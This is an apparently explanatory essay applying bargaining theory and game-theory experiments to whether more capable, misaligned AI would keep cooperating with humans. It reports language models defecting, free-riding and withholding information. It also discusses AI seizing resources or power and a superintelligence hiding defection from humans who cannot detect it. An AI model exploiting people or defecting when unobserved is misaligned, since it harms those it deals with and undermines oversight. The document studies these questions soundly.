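# Whether growing capability raises or lowers an AI's incentive to cooperate with humans

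## What an incentive to cooperate is

An agent has an incentive to cooperate with another when cooperating gets it more of what it wants than its best alternative would. Economists and game theorists use the idea to study buyers and sellers, employers and unions, and rival states. Researchers now apply it to a possible future in which AI systems are far more capable than people. Some expect such systems to keep cooperating with humans because they benefit from it, while others expect that benefit to shrink as the systems learn to do without human help.

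*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does. That definition is enough for the rest of this report, so using words such as "wants" and "prefers" here doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

### An AI that hires a town

Suppose an AI runs a data centre beside a river, and a nearby town can maintain the machines. All figures are in millions of dollars a year. The AI's computing is worth 100 to it with the town's help and 40 with only its own clumsy robots. Before the data centre came, the town earned 30 from farms watered by the river. The AI now takes most of that water for cooling, nobody can stop it, and the farms earn only 15. If the townspeople take the maintenance job, they give up farming and their only income is the fee the AI pays, say 20.

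The AI's *capability* is how much it can achieve towards its goals with a given set of resources, for example how much computing it gets from the same machines, land and water.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they fail to agree, including any harm they then do each other. It is 40 for the AI and 15 for the town. A party's *gain from agreement* is what it gets by cooperating minus what it gets at the disagreement point, and it measures the party's incentive to cooperate. At a fee of 20, the AI keeps 80, so it gains 40, and the town gains 5.

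Any fee between 15 and 60 would leave both sides better off than no deal, so both have a reason to agree on a fee, but they disagree about what it should be. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo 2000) gives the example of a house whose owner would sell for £50,000 or more and whose buyer would pay up to £70,000. Both want the sale, but they disagree about how to divide the £20,000 difference.

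An *outside option* is an alternative that a party can leave the bargain for, such as another partner or doing the work itself. The AI's robots are one, and a second town down the road would be another. If talks end for good, each side takes its best outside option, and its disagreement point is the value of that option minus any damage the other side does. But talks can also drag on. In *Bargaining with Outside Options*, Binmore and Eguia (2017) distinguish deadlock from a final break, because what a party has while it bargains may differ a good deal from what it gets by leaving. Muthoo's house owner, for example, still lives in her house during the talks, whether or not another buyer is waiting.

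The *no-interaction baseline* is what a party would have if the other did not exist. For humans this means their situation before AI, so the town's baseline is 30. The AI's is 40, its output with no human contribution. (Without humans nobody would have built the AI in the first place, but the baseline concerns what it could produce now, and Mohseni sets the question of its origin aside.)

The town's baseline is 30, but its disagreement point is only 15 because the AI uses the river to cool its machines. If the AI used seawater instead, the farms would still bring in 30, and the townspeople would turn down any fee below that. Bargaining protects a party only down to its disagreement point, so it gives the town no claim to the 30 it used to earn. This kind of gap can arise without a war. Mohseni points out that an AI also lowers what people can fall back on when it outbids them for land, energy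 and materials.

*Leverage* is the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to harm it. The townspeople can reduce the AI's output from 100 to 40 by refusing to work. Suppose they could also cut its power line, which would take away another 25. The AI's disagreement point would then be 15, and it would give up as much as 85 for a deal.

### Will it deal, on what terms, and is anyone better off?

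People often treat three questions about such a deal as one: whether the AI prefers dealing with humans to not dealing with them, what terms the humans get, and whether the humans end up better off than they were before AI. Small changes to the example can give these questions different answers. The "good robots" in the table produce 75 without the town.

| Case | AI without the town | Town without a deal | Fee | AI's gain | Town's gain | Town compared with before AI |
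|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River cooling, clumsy robots | 40 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 10 worse |
| River cooling, good robots | 75 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 worse |
| Seawater cooling, clumsy robots | 40 | 30 | 32 | 28 | 2 | 2 better |

In every row both sides prefer the deal to no deal. With the river and the clumsy robots, though, the terms are lopsided and the town is poorer than it was before the data centre came. More generally, Mohseni writes that an agreement can be "peaceful, efficient, and acceptable to both parties" and still leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

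The good robots don't change the fee or the town's loss. They only make the AI need the town less, so there is less to share out. The terms look much fairer because each side now gains 5, but an even split of the gains from a deal is no evidence that the weaker party has come out ahead.

With seawater cooling, the town gains only 2 of the 30 that the deal creates, while the AI gains 28. Philosophers call a deal mutually beneficial exploitation when both parties gain but the terms are unfair. In an example from John Locke, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. The captain may well be glad to pay if the alternative is losing the ship. Whether a 28 to 2 split is unfair in the same sense depends on one's theory of fairness, which is one reason to consider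 the terms of a deal separately from who is better off.

The river cases have a human parallel too. *Blackmail Unproductive Exchanges Fraud and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness* (Wysocki, 2024) discusses what the philosopher Robert Nozick called an unproductive exchange, in which one person pays another but would be better off if the other had nothing to do with him. Nozick thought this was reason enough to prohibit such exchanges. The town's position is not quite the same, because it sells real work for real money, but it shares the feature that matters here, which is that the people sign willingly and would still rather the data centre had never come.

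An argument can therefore be right about one of these questions without answering the others. Showing that humans will always have something to sell establishes that an AI may want to deal with them, but not how large the fee will be or whether it makes up for the river. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a *mutualism*. They compare each species with how it would do alone, so a deal counts as a mutualism only if both sides do better than the no-interaction baseline.

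Conversely, an AI that has no use for the town need not harm it. If the robots made the townspeople's work unnecessary and the cooling water came from the sea, there would be no cooperation, but the farms would still bring in 30.

### Paying, caring and being able

So far the AI has treated the town purely as a supplier. It might also value the townspeople's welfare as an end in itself, and the weight it gives their welfare is its *care* (called alignment in the formal models). Care can protect people who have nothing to sell. Suppose the AI no longer needs the town's labour, and seawater cooling costs 5 a year more than river cooling. An AI with no care uses the river and saves the 5. If the AI instead counts each dollar of the town's income as half a dollar of its own, it pays for seawater, because the 15 that the farms would otherwise lose counts as 7.5, which is more than the 5 it would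 save.

The two motives can be hard to tell apart from outside while cooperation still benefits the cooperator. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play 38 standard games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each and two who defect earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always earns more in the round itself, so cooperating raises a player's total only if it keeps the other player cooperating in later rounds, which it can't do in the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Its written reasoning also shifted from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the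 last round, compared with a typical 10 to 20% for human players.

Gemini's pattern is typical of a model that cooperates for the payoff. Claude's is harder to interpret. Affonso takes it as a sign that Claude has come to value cooperation in itself, but grants that Claude may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. In that case, the apparent kindness would be a strategic mistake, and a better strategist might not make it. Points in a game are also very different from human welfare.

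The ability to cooperate well is separate from both motives. An AI may have good reason to work with the town but schedule the work badly, or be able to coordinate well but have no reason to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separates skill from willingness in an experiment. Ten copies of a language model worked for twenty rounds on tasks that each required information held by other copies. A copy neither gained nor lost by sharing its information, and every copy had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

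OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of what perfect play would have produced. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when software answered every request and it only had to ask and submit, but 15% when software did the asking and it only had to help. This shows that o3 could do the work but withheld information. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching 86% when it only had to help and 26% when it had to ask and submit. A small bonus for sharing helped with models that had withheld information, while step-by-step instructions helped those that had struggled to ask and submit.

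Across the eight models, general capability did not predict how well the group did. Eight models are too few to rule out a connection, and these were from 2025. But o3 shows that a system can be skilled at a shared task without being willing to help with it. Showing that a superintelligence would be extremely good at cooperation therefore doesn't show that it would want to cooperate.

### Why the test case is an AI that does not share our goals

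An AI that fully shared human goals would have no conflict with humans to bargain over, as Mohseni notes. It would spare the river without payment or any other incentive. The claim that cooperation benefits an AI matters only when the AI is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differ from ours.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) uses the strictest version of misalignment, in which the AI gives human welfare no weight. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. Its best outcome is to steal the zinc and get away with it, its second best is to buy the zinc, and its worst is to steal it and be punished. It therefore buys when it expects to be punished for stealing. Because the AI doesn't care about the owners, any cooperation must come from incentives alone.

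Real systems may well fall somewhere between no care and full agreement with human goals. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that we usually get good behaviour from one another by a mix of means, making crime difficult and also teaching children that it is wrong. Setting care to zero is a way to find out how much we can achieve just by making bad behaviour difficult, not a prediction about what anyone will build.

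### What capability changes

In an essay on AIs seizing power, Carlsmith also argues that finding some reason for an AI to do so is not enough to establish an incentive. One has to compare the AI's best option that involves going rogue with its best option that does not, considering the odds of success, the consequences of failure and what the AI would have to do along the way. Reasons for cooperating need the same comparison. Suppose the robots in the data centre improve until they produce 90 alone. The townspeople's work would still add 10, so the AI has some reason to want it. But they can earn 15 from what is left of their farms, so no fee suits both sides and the AI does without them.

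Growing capability can change both sides of that comparison. The AI in the earlier example makes 100 with the town and 40 without it, so the town's work is worth 60 to it. A more capable successor might double both figures, to 200 and 80. The town's work would then be worth 120, and at the old fee of 20 the AI's gain from agreement would rise from 40 to 100. A different successor might make 200 with the town and 190 without it. The town's work would then be worth only 10, too little for a deal.

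The two successors differ in *independence*, the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without human help. Independence stays at 40% in one case and rises to 95% in the other. In Mohseni's model, capability multiplies output with and without human help by the same factor, so the largest share of its resources that an AI with no care would give up for that help changes only if its independence changes. Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability, and argues for the assumption, but does not derive it from the model.

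An AI has other alternatives to cooperating with humans besides doing the work itself. Greater capability may give it access to new suppliers, or make it more likely to succeed in taking something by force, as with Thompson's zinc. Greater capability may also make human work more valuable to the AI, if it finds better uses for that work. Whether a more capable AI has more or less reason to cooperate depends on whether the value of cooperating grows faster than the value of its best alternative.

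## The argument that a superintelligence would cooperate

One hopeful view is that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would cooperate with humans out of self-interest. Trade, promises and the division of labour have made people much better off than they would be alone. A superintelligence would understand this at least as well as people do, so on this view it would cooperate even if it did not care about humans at all.

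Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. More capable agents are better at finding and keeping mutually beneficial arrangements.
2. Humans will always have something worth trading for.
3. Trading with humans gets an AI more than seizing what they have or ignoring them.
4. The advantage of trading does not shrink as the AI's capability grows.

Premise 1 concerns skill, and the other three concern payoffs. Premise 4 matters most, because it extends the conclusion from today's AI to a superintelligence. In the data-centre example, the AI with clumsy robots gains 40 a year by hiring the town, so premises 2 and 3 hold. Its successor makes 190 of its 200 without help, so premise 4 fails, however good the successor is at making deals. All four premises concern whether an AI would deal with humans, not what terms the humans would get.

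*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the boldest defence of premise 1: "Defection is a strategy that works only under conditions of limited modelling capacity." Defection here means pursuing a goal at the expense of the wider system, as a cancer cell does in a body. On this view, a mind that could foresee every consequence would not defect, because it would see that defecting destroys the system it depends on.

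But foresight gives an AI this reason to cooperate only while it depends on that system. An AI with perfect foresight but clumsy robots would hire the townspeople, while one with good enough robots would foresee that it could manage without them. The essay also predicts that AI trained on human writing will absorb human values, but an AI that helped people because of those values would be acting out of care rather than for gain.

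Other versions of the argument are milder. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) conclude from their experiments in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* that the social skills behind cooperation appear to be growing as AI models get better at reasoning. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole field works on an unstated bet, which they think is a bad one, that scaling up capability will eventually produce cooperation as it has produced better reasoning and coding.

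### Does capability favour any one option?

A more cautious argument is that greater capability makes almost everything easier. A more capable AI would find it easier to eliminate humans, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so we cannot predict from capability alone which it would choose. For example, if people learned to kill whole schools of jellyfish with a burst of electromagnetic energy, they could wipe out jellyfish altogether, but the same technology might let a diver deal with just the one jellyfish in the way, which would be less trouble. An AI that wanted more electricity could likewise seize the grid, but it could also invent a better way of generating power, or share the existing supply to avoid a fight.

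Cooperation might benefit the most from greater capability. People have never traded with ants for work such as inspecting narrow pipes, partly because we can't explain the job to them. If the main obstacles to cooperation between species are the difficulty of spotting opportunities and of communicating about them, a very capable AI should be better than people at overcoming both.

The power to destroy humanity is not a reason to do it, as this neutrality argument holds. The argument also weakens the hopeful view, because if capability favours no option, it does not favour cooperation. But capability can change what an agent chooses even when it reduces the resources needed for every option by the same proportion. Suppose an AI can drive the town out and take all its land, hire the townspeople, or work around them, and that greater capability halves the resources each option takes.

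| Option | Value to the AI | Cost at first | Net value at first | Cost later | Net value later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive the town out | 60 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Hire the townspeople | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Work around them | 20 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

At first the AI does best by hiring the town. Once both costs halve, it does best by driving the town out, even though the ratio between the costs hasn't changed. If the figures were swapped, so that hiring was worth 60 and cost 50 while driving the town out was worth 40 and cost 20, halving the costs would instead make the AI switch from driving the town out to hiring it.

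As its options become easier, an AI is more likely to choose the one it valued most but had found too difficult. If the difficulty kept falling towards zero, only the AI's values would matter. The question is therefore what it would do if everything were easy, which depends on its goals and on what humans have to offer.

### What a count of peaceful species can show

According to the neutrality argument, if capability favours neither cooperation nor conflict, the best guide to the future is how agents with conflicting goals have got along in the past, and mostly they have not destroyed each other. Humans could exterminate bees, but farmers have reason to protect them because they pollinate crops. People and jellyfish sometimes hurt each other, but swimming away is usually easier than fighting. Most people never think about plankton. Humans avoid or ignore huge numbers of ocean species, so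 extermination is a small share of relationships between species. A bee that worried about the rise of humans ten thousand years ago would have worried too much, and by the same reasoning perhaps we are worrying too much about AI.

These cases show that very unequal parties can live in peace even when the stronger one does not care about the weaker, but it is much harder to estimate from them how likely such peace is.

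Suppose a world has 1,000 species besides humans, and 980 of them use nothing that humans want. The other 20 live on land that people want to farm, and 12 of those die out. Humans then have peaceful relations with 98.8% of all the species, but with only 40% of those living on land that humans want. Which figure is relevant to our relations with an AI depends on whether it would want the land, energy and materials that people use, and we can't learn that by counting species.

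The large number of peaceful cases also overstates the strength of the evidence. People have little use for the open ocean, and thousands of plankton species do well for much that same reason, so they are closer to one observation than to thousands. A survey of living species also leaves out any that a stronger neighbour has already wiped out.

The forecast also depends on what counts as peaceful. It classifies mosquitoes as a species that humans merely avoid, because people kill them in vast numbers without threatening mosquitoes as a whole. It also treats domestication as a possible form of mutualism between AI and humans. By these standards, an AI that killed a great many people or kept people as livestock might not count as a catastrophe. A low probability of extermination would therefore be little evidence of whether people would end up better or worse off than if they had no interaction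 with the AI.

Most importantly, a count taken at one point in time doesn't test premise 4, which is about change. The bee case would be relevant to that premise if we knew how farmers would treat bees once a machine could pollinate crops for less.

### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Premise 1, that more capable agents are better at cooperating, is easier to test. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists four things that cooperation requires: understanding the other party, communicating with it, making commitments it can believe, and building institutions such as norms and laws. Intelligence plausibly helps with each. But Dafoe and colleagues also warn that some of these abilities are closely related to coercive ones. For example, an agent that understands what people fear and can make believable commitments is well placed to threaten them.

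Experimenters usually study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are those described earlier, and your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects forever. Always cooperating earns you 3 a round, while defecting earns you 5 once and 1 a round after that. If each round has a probability *p* of leading to another, the expected totals are 3/(1 − *p*) for cooperating and 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) for defecting. Cooperating earns at least as much whenever *p* is 1/2 or more. A more intelligent player might see this sooner, and might make fewer of the mistakes that set off retaliation.

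In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested participants' abstract reasoning and sorted them into higher- and lower-scoring groups that were otherwise very similar. Participants played only within their own group. In a prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of another round, both kinds of group began by cooperating at about the same rate. Over the session, cooperation rose to nearly 100% in the high-scoring groups and declined in the low-scoring ones. When the chance of another round was only 50%, intelligence made no clear difference. Proto and colleagues found that intelligence had a strong effect where players had to weigh a gain now against a larger loss later. They also sorted people by conscientiousness and agreeableness, but those traits had only a temporary effect.

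Garett Jones had found a similar pattern in older data. *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008) compares repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average score on the SAT, the standard American admissions test. Universities with high scores also differ from others in wealth and much else, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that sorts individuals.

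Premise 1 therefore has decent support in a restricted form when applied to people. Intelligence helps players maintain an arrangement that already benefits both of them.

### Do reasoning models give more or less?

For AI, the natural comparison is between ordinary language models and *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Early results went against premise 1. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game with four players. Each player keeps its money or puts it into a common pot, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. Each dollar put in the pot returns 50 cents to every player, so the giver loses 50 cents while the group gains a dollar.

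Each model played a single round 100 times. The table shows how often it contributed.

| Developer | Models | Ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

Li and Shirado also kept the model the same and varied only the reasoning. When they had GPT-4o work through fifteen steps before deciding, it contributed 33% of the time instead of 96%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the procedure may have pushed it towards selfishness as well as making it reason for longer.

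A single round is also a poor test of premise 1, because nobody can return a favour or punish a free-rider. There is no arrangement to find or keep, so contributing is just a gift. The drop does suggest that reasoning makes models less generous.

The repeated version comes closer to testing the argument. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less the group earned overall. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that there would be ten rounds, so the models had less reason to invest in a relationship than the human players had.

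Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, a copy had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and it could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model from Meta, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in the experiment that inspired this one. Copies of o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, contributed 5.4.

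As the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from low to medium to high, contributions rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. But earnings per round fell from 43.7 to 41.5 and then 37.0. At high effort, the copies earned less than the 40 each would have earned if none had contributed, rewarded or punished. Punishment also became more common relative to reward. Each punishment token took 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so enforcement probably used up more than cooperation produced.

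These models are all old now, and experiments from 2026 gave different results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in four dilemmas. In single-round games, every model defected every time, whether or not it used reasoning, so models without reasoning were no longer the more cooperative ones.

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation benefit a selfish player. The models could play repeatedly, see one another's past behaviour, let a mediator decide for them, or sign contracts that paid players for particular actions. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing. When the researchers simulated a population in which the higher-earning models spread, cooperation under these mechanisms increased. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so they were cooperating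 for their own gain.

This is the best evidence for premise 1 among current systems, but it only suggests that capable agents use good arrangements when they have them. The experimenters supplied the contracts and made them binding. Premise 1 also requires agents to find such arrangements themselves and keep to them when they could break them.

In the experiments by de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against computer programs. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous program and 18% of the time with an extortionate one. The extortionate program cooperated just often enough that its partner gained by cooperating, but it kept most of the benefit. Over a long game, cooperating with such a program earns more points than defecting. The models mostly defected, so they were not simply maximising points. If an AI responds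 to unequal terms this way, it may turn down deals that would leave it better off.

De Melo and colleagues also tried a game in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does. Older models without built-in reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying their partner, while the three newer models cooperated every time. Greater capability helped here, since the older models did worse for themselves whenever they defected. But in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, the newer models differed. Against a generous program, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on its partner's reputation and, if that was bad, on the facial expressions the program displayed.

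A model's developer may affect how much it cooperates more than its reasoning ability does. In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. As the models became more capable, cooperation fell among OpenAI's, from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's, from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. These trends are rough, because the smaller models played against one another, while most of the largest played only against fixed strategies.

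Other abilities don't reliably lead to cooperation either. In one comparison in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round of a game and 25% when it could see 80, while Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time however many rounds it could see. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues where models lost nothing by sharing information, the smaller o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result and o3 only 17%.

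*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* lists a demonstration that more intelligent artificial systems defect more among the findings that would change its author's mind. The 2025 experiments appeared to show this, but the 2026 experiments suggest instead that newer models respond more closely to what a game rewards, though habits from their training also influence their behavior. If so, they will cooperate with humans only when doing so is rewarded, and the argument that a superintelligence would cooperate will depend on premises 2 to 4.

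### Why results among equals may not carry over

Nearly all these experiments give the players equal positions. Each can hurt the other by defecting, neither can take the other's points, and neither can do better by leaving. The experimenter fixes the payoffs, so a player's intelligence doesn't change its alternatives. In effect, the experiments test premise 1 while holding premise 4 true by design.

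Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without that protection, the stronger player earns *v* points a round instead of 1 after cooperation breaks down, because it can find another partner or work alone. Cooperating earns it 3 a round, while defecting earns it 5 once and *v* a round after that. The stronger player does at least as well by cooperating only if *p*, the chance of another round, is at least 2/(5 − *v*).

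| What the stronger player earns after a breakdown | Chance of another round it needs in order to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 100% |

At 3 points a round, the stronger player does just as well without a partner, so the threat of losing one doesn't deter it from defecting. The weaker player's position has not changed, and it would still cooperate at 50%. Greater intelligence doesn't make the stronger player more likely to cooperate, because a player that understands the game better will see sooner that it can defect without ending up worse off.

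The threat also works only if the weaker player notices the defection. Suppose again that payoffs are equal and there is a 75% chance of another round. If a defector earns 5 a round until its partner catches it, and 1 a round after that, the partner must have at least a one in three chance of catching it in each round. Otherwise defecting is the better choice. Two people of similar ability can usually manage that. Humans dealing with a superintelligence might not, since the abilities that make it a good partner would also help it hide what it was doing.

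There is some direct evidence that a gap in ability can hurt cooperation even when payoffs stay equal. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. This lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the more intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower ability. They also used a game in which both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. When the difference in payoffs was small, disclosure made coordination harder because the more intelligent players tried to force their favourite outcome.

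The gaps in that experiment were between people. They may not predict how an AI would treat humans, but they undermine the inference from "intelligent people cooperate well with each other" to "a superintelligence would cooperate well with us".

### Can a lone problem-solver learn to cooperate?

Trivedi and colleagues, four of whom work at Google DeepMind, raise a different objection to premise 1. They argue that cooperation is a process in which many agents, all adjusting to one another, settle on a good way of living together and revise it as things change. They reject the idea that it is a skill a single agent can have more or less of. On their view, an AI might solve every problem that stays fixed and still be bad at taking part in this process.

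In one hypothetical example, three rival AI systems book restaurant tables for their users on a Friday evening in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to keep its options open. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems treat the phantom bookings as real demand and raise prices. Although every system has done its own job perfectly, hundreds of people can't get a table in restaurants that have empty ones.

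Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers mostly train AI as if others would not react to how it behaves. A model learns from a fixed body of text, then from a fixed measure of what people like, and is then given fixed tests. The usual mathematical description of such learning assumes that the probability of the next situation *s*′ depends only on the present situation *s* and the action *a*, written *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Once the AI is in use, people, companies and other AIs react to its overall way of behaving, called its policy, π. The probabilities then become *P*<sub>π</sub>(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which change whenever the policy changes. For example, if a policy exploits a pattern in old data, everyone else has a reason to break that pattern.

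Training can therefore raise an AI's score on past data while lowering its performance in the world. In Trivedi and colleagues' formal treatment, this happens when the losses from other agents' reactions outweigh the direct gains. They expect the problem to worsen as capability grows, because deeper exploitation gives other agents a stronger reason to adapt, but they do not prove that a superintelligence would meet the condition.

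A defender of premise 1 can answer that a superintelligence would predict people's reactions too. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a forecast changes the behaviour it is about. Decades of better models have not made financial markets predictable over long periods, because traders act on any pattern they find and so remove it. An AI that models people who are modelling the AI also faces a regress that it has to cut off somewhere. They add that even if an AI could forecast perfectly, people in an open society would still expect a chance to contest decisions that affect them and would resist an arrangement they see as illegitimate.

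The market comparison does not fully support the argument. Traders with better models often make money, even though nobody can forecast prices years ahead. A superintelligence might likewise manage its relations with humans well without foreseeing all their responses, especially if it kept learning after its release.

Trivedi and colleagues think competition could supply the missing training, by driving out systems that cooperate badly, only when agents meet repeatedly, can identify one another, and can punish bad behaviour before it does too much damage. But AI systems often deal with strangers through intermediaries, and their developers can retrain them at any time. This view fits Tewolde and colleagues' finding that cooperation fell sharply when partners kept changing.

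Trivedi and colleagues propose training and testing AI among partners that adapt to it, and designing the institutions around AI as carefully as the AI itself. The computer programs in de Melo and colleagues' experiments followed fixed rules, so the experiments could not show how a model performs with a partner that changes its approach.

All of this concerns ability and training more than incentive. An AI trained among partners that adapt could become excellent at reaching agreements with humans and yet no longer gain anything from them. The claim that exploitation undermines itself also assumes that the people being exploited can respond in time and with some effect. Trivedi and colleagues themselves point out that developers can change a model in days, while laws, skills and customs take months or years to catch up. If that gap grew wide enough, an AI could exploit people for a long time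 before their response harmed it.

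## How better alternatives change a bargain

Premise 4 of the argument for a cooperative superintelligence is that the advantage of trading with humans does not shrink as an AI becomes more capable. The experiments with language models held each player's alternatives fixed. With bargaining theory, we can vary those alternatives and work out how much the AI gains from a deal and what terms the humans get.

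### Splitting the gains

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect to get when they can benefit from working together in more than one way. He didn't model the haggling. Instead he set conditions that the outcome should meet, and showed that only one outcome meets them all. In plain words, the conditions are:

- The parties don't settle for a deal if another deal would be better for both.
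- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the one they choose.
- Changing the units in which we measure one party's satisfaction doesn't change the deal.

The parties choose the deal that meets these conditions, which is the one that maximises the product of their gains from agreement, (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(*u*<sub>H</sub> − *d*<sub>H</sub>). Here *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>H</sub> are what the AI and the humans get from a deal, and *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>H</sub> are what they get without one.

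To prove this, we can choose the units so that each party gains 1 from the deal with the largest product of gains. If the gains from another possible deal added up to more than 2, some gamble between the two deals would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product. We can then add imaginary deals to the real ones to form a larger, symmetric set in which the gains still never total more than 2. The parties' positions in this larger set are identical, so they gain 1 each. Ruling out the imaginary deals doesn't change their choice, so they also gain 1 each in the real bargain.

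In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Jack also gave Bill his hat, the gains would be 14 and 3, and the product only 42. Bill's and Jack's units are on different scales, so these figures don't show that Bill did better than Jack.

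The answer is simpler when the parties can divide money freely and each values every extra dollar equally. Let *S* be the total they have to divide if they cooperate. However they divide it, their gains add up to *S* − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>H</sub>, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each side therefore gains half:

AI's gain from agreement = (*S* − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>H</sub>)/2

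AI's payoff = *d*<sub>A</sub> + (*S* − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>H</sub>)/2

The data-centre example assumed a fee of 20, but we can use this formula to predict it. With river cooling and clumsy robots, the gains total 45 (100 − 40 − 15), so each side gains 22.5 and the fee is 37.5. The town is then 7.5 better off than before the data centre came. With the good robots, the gains total only 10 (100 − 75 − 15) and the fee falls to 20, which leaves the town 10 worse off.

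Equal gains in money depend on both sides valuing each extra dollar equally. Suppose neither side gets anything without a deal, and the townspeople are poor enough to care much more about their first dollars than their last. If their satisfaction is the square root of their income, they would be as happy with a certain 25 as with an even chance of 100 or nothing. The product is then largest when they get 33 of the 100 and the AI gets 67, so the side less willing to risk losing the deal gets less money.

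### As the AI's alternatives improve

The table applies the formula to some round numbers, with both sides again valuing every dollar equally.

| Total with a deal | AI without a deal | Humans without a deal | AI gets | Humans get | Each side's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 85 | 20 | 85 | 20 | No deal |
| 200 | 60 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 60 |

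When the AI's disagreement payoff rises from 20 to 60 and nothing else changes, its income rises from 50 to 70 but its gain from agreement falls from 30 to 10. Each extra dollar the AI could make without humans raises its income by 50 cents, lowers theirs by 50 cents, and reduces its gain from agreement by 50 cents. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, point out that all the best-known theories of bargaining imply this result when people can divide a sum freely and don't mind risk.

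At 85, the two sides make no deal, because they would get a total of 105 separately and only 100 by cooperating.

The last row shows how premise 4 could be true. The AI can do as well alone as in the second row, but cooperation now produces 200, so the AI gains 60 from cooperating, twice as much as at the start. The humans also do better, getting 80 instead of 50.

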